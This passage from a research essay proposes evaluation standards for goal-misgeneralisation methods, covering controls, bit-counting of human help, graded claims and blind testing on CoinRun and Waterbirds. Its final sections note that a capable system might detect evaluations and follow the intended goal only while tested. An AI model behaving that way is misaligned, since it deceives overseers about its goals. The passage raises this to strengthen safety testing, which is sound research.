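The last control works only if researchers test the same trained agent in both places. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes a simple method for VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures in which the distribution of answers is roughly inverted between training and test. The method pairs training questions with random pictures and penalises the model for still giving the original correct answers. The table shows overall accuracy at two strengths of this penalty.

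| Model | VQA-CP test | Held-out VQA-CP training data | After retraining on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 38.82% | 64.73% | 59.93% |
| Penalty of 5 | 51.15% | 59.28% | 59.22% |
| Penalty of 12 | 55.37% | 54.24% | 57.24% |

The stronger penalty gave a better test score than any published method in the comparison. It also lowered the score on questions like those in training by more than ten points, though the drop appeared to be less than three after retraining on the more balanced data. In CoinRun, the equivalent check takes very little work because it needs no new training. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how the ACE agent scored on the original kind of level after it trained on test levels.

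### An account of the information supplied

Two methods with the same score may have received very different amounts of help. Every paper should therefore list what the system and its training procedure received beyond the original training data: unlabelled test data, further practice, labels, settings and human answers.

Human choices are the easiest to count. Picking one of $K$ hypotheses supplies at most

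$$\log_2 K$$

bits, which means one bit for two hypotheses, two bits for four and about 3.3 for ten. Several choices add up. The same formula covers settings chosen by test score, so picking the best of 20 supplies up to 4.3 bits.

The count matters because a person can do the generalising for a method. A program could write 1,024 reward functions, one for every object and place it can detect in the game, and let a person pick one. The result might be a perfect coin-seeker, but the person would have supplied ten bits of information by choosing, and the program little except a long list. A method that offers two candidates, one of them right, does much more of the generalising itself, because the person supplies only one bit.

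The number of bits doesn't measure how much a piece of information helps, so the account should also include the exact question, what the person saw, and what they already knew about the benchmark. There is no obvious way to count the hypotheses that a written instruction such as "coins, not walls" chooses between, so researchers should print the instruction in full.

It also helps to distinguish what people had to prepare from the information that reached the final system. DivDis used 16 labelled examples to choose between two hypotheses. Somebody had to label all 16, but the choice added only one bit of information to the final classifier. Training on the examples instead could have added up to 16 bits.

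An experiment by Daniels and colleagues shows that extra labels can help one method a lot and another hardly at all. On the Waterbirds pictures, they trained the second hypothesis on separate labels for the background, instead of the bird labels that both hypotheses normally learn from.

| Method | Accuracy for birds, without and with background labels | Accuracy for backgrounds, without and with them |
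|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 60.2% → 89.6% | 68.7% → 91.8% |
| DivDis | 91.0% → 91.7% | 72.9% → 92.4% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% → 92.5% | 90.7% → 94.8% |

The three methods look almost equally good when they are given the labels, but ACE is far ahead on backgrounds without them. A paper that reported only the scores with labels, and didn't mention that labels were used, would have misled readers about how much each method can discover by itself.

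For ACE's result on CoinRun, the account would list the images from 50 test levels, the further practice on such levels, the two hypotheses, the exploration, which was mainly to the right, the one bit of information from a human, and Fortune's report of earlier progress with fewer examples. The entries for ACE's internal settings and abandoned runs would be blank, and a reviewer could ask for the missing information.

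No account can quantify what the designers knew while they were designing. The only way to deal with that is to limit the claim according to what they could have known.

### Four grades of claim

Each grade below requires the normalised score, the controls and the account. The grades differ in how much the designers knew about the test.

| Grade | What a pass licenses | Published results that reach it |
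|---|---|---|
| Passed with the ambiguity known | "Solves this benchmark, given the information listed" | Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest |
| Passed blind within one environment | "Copes with unforeseen ambiguities in this game" | None |
| Passed blind across environments | "Copes with unforeseen pairs of goals in unfamiliar games of this kind" | None |
| Passed with an unknown number of goals | "Solves goal misgeneralisation in environments of this kind" | None |

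The three blind grades should also cover enough independent ambiguities to limit the plausible failure rate. For example, passing all 59 of 59 would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A paper that tests fewer should state its weaker limit on the failure rate in the same sentence as its claim that the benchmark is solved.

The lowest grade is useful. A company that knows which cue misleads its classifier wants a method that works on that cue, whether or not the designers also knew about it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared their methods with both a ceiling and the proxy reward, and the strongest combination did well in all three environments, but they did not try a tailored trick. These results support a claim about finding rare conflicts when the reward is already right. They are not a blind test, because the ambiguities in all three environments were known.

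On present evidence, ACE's CoinRun result falls short of the lowest grade. It would probably pass only if the ceiling were surprisingly low, and most of the controls are missing. It is fair to say that ACE made substantial progress on CoinRun with one bit of human help. The 2025 version did better on Waterbirds, but it was still weak on the hardest combination of bird and background, and the experiment had no ceiling for comparison.

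The closest thing to a blind result comes from the watermark shortcut in ImageNet, and it is discouraging. Li and colleagues compared eleven methods that did not target watermarks, and none of them handled the shortcut.

A method that passes one grade can still fail the grade below. For example, it might do well across many secret games but fail on CoinRun because its detector misses small objects. Papers should report such failures next to the higher grade.

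### How this compares with recent guidance

General advice on benchmarks supports much of this standard, though none of it was written for hidden ambiguities. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They looked at construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (Agreement between reviewers was moderate where two of them read the same paper, so the percentages are approximate.)

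Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring school maths, but want more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning. CoinRun scores can be over-read in the same way, as a measure of goal misgeneralisation as a whole when they cover only one game. Bean and colleagues also warn that when many people work to improve on a popular benchmark, new techniques become specially suited to it, and they recommend keeping some items back. For a goal misgeneralisation benchmark, that advice is too weak if the items are levels, because a new level contains the same ambiguity as the others.

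*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, which limits the claims they can make, and to record every change to the procedure. It calls preregistration best practice and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It excludes evaluations of agents and of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't formally cover goal misgeneralisation tests. Its advice still applies to them, with one important change.

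The guidance recommends using 70–80% of a benchmark's items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, with no overlap. If researchers split CoinRun levels this way, the designers would learn about the moving coin from the tuning set. The split has to be by ambiguity, so that each ambiguity appears in only one set. The proportions, which the guidance calls a rule of thumb, should change too. With 100 ambiguities, a final set of 20 would be too small to show a low failure rate, so it would be better to keep 59 for the final test and use 41 for tuning.

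*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* is older but closer to the problem. It recommends testing on several kinds and degrees of change between training and test, and reporting more than one number. Following this advice would mean breaking scores down by ambiguity and by mix rate, much as proposed here.

Testing on hidden data is also becoming more common. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST now assesses models on blind datasets in a closed environment, starting with image analysis. Hiding the images doesn't hide the ambiguity if the designers know what kind of cue will mislead the model, but an organisation that can keep a dataset secret could presumably keep an ambiguity secret too.

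### Would the bar stop early work?

A reviewer who demanded 59 secret ambiguities in 2023 might have prevented the ACE experiment from being published, because no custodian existed to provide them. If every new idea had to meet the highest standard, only large laboratories would have the resources to pursue one.

The grades limit what a paper can claim and don't determine whether it should be published, so a reviewer can ask for a missing control without rejecting the paper. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models (2025)* similarly treats missing information about baselines or metrics as typically a reason to request a revision. It also reminds reviewers that a benchmark's popularity doesn't make it valid.

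The controls take little compute compared with the original training. In the ACE experiment, three of the five controls (equal exposure, wrong assumptions and the other goal) would have needed new agents. Thirty runs of each, at 100,000 steps per run, come to 9 million steps, or 4.5% of what the standard agent needed. Fitting the hypotheses again would take some additional compute. A ceiling agent may need as much training as the standard agent, and averaging several would multiply that amount. A benchmark's maintainers could train the ceiling agents once and publish the scores for everyone.

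Small teams can also get some blind evidence without a custodian. Two teams could each write five ambiguities for the other. Passing all five would still be compatible with a failure rate of 45%, so it would not justify calling the problem solved, but it would be more informative than another success on CoinRun.

The objection is still partly right for very large models. Teams that can't afford the repetitions will have to make narrower claims, so some methods that work will get less credit than they deserve.

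### What about far more capable systems?

A method could earn the top grade with small agents in simple games and still fail in a system that plans, writes code and has learned a great deal about people. Such a system can represent goals that don't exist in those games. It may also detect when it is being tested, and if it followed the intended goal only then, it would pass every grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that a model can be aware of this without mentioning it.

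A partial remedy could also make a system more dangerous by improving its capabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the concern that a technique might make a system's skills carry over to new situations but not its goal, producing a more competent agent with the wrong aim.

One reason for hope is that minimax-regret training might work better as systems become more capable, because a more capable system should make a more capable adversary. This argument is plausible, but the training would still depend on correct rewards in the rare situations that the adversary finds.

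The top grade should never count as evidence that an advanced system is safe. It should apply only to a stated kind of agent, size of agent and kind of environment, and it should lapse when any of these changes substantially. Failure is somewhat more informative, because there is no reason to trust a method with harder distinctions if it can't separate coins from walls. But a method that depends on understanding instructions may fail in a tiny network and still work in a large language model.

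Researchers can learn more by repeating the same blind test with agents of several sizes. If the normalised score rises with size while the swap test and the other controls hold, they have some reason to expect the method to work in the next larger model. If the score falls, a pass with small agents is weak evidence that the method will work in large ones.
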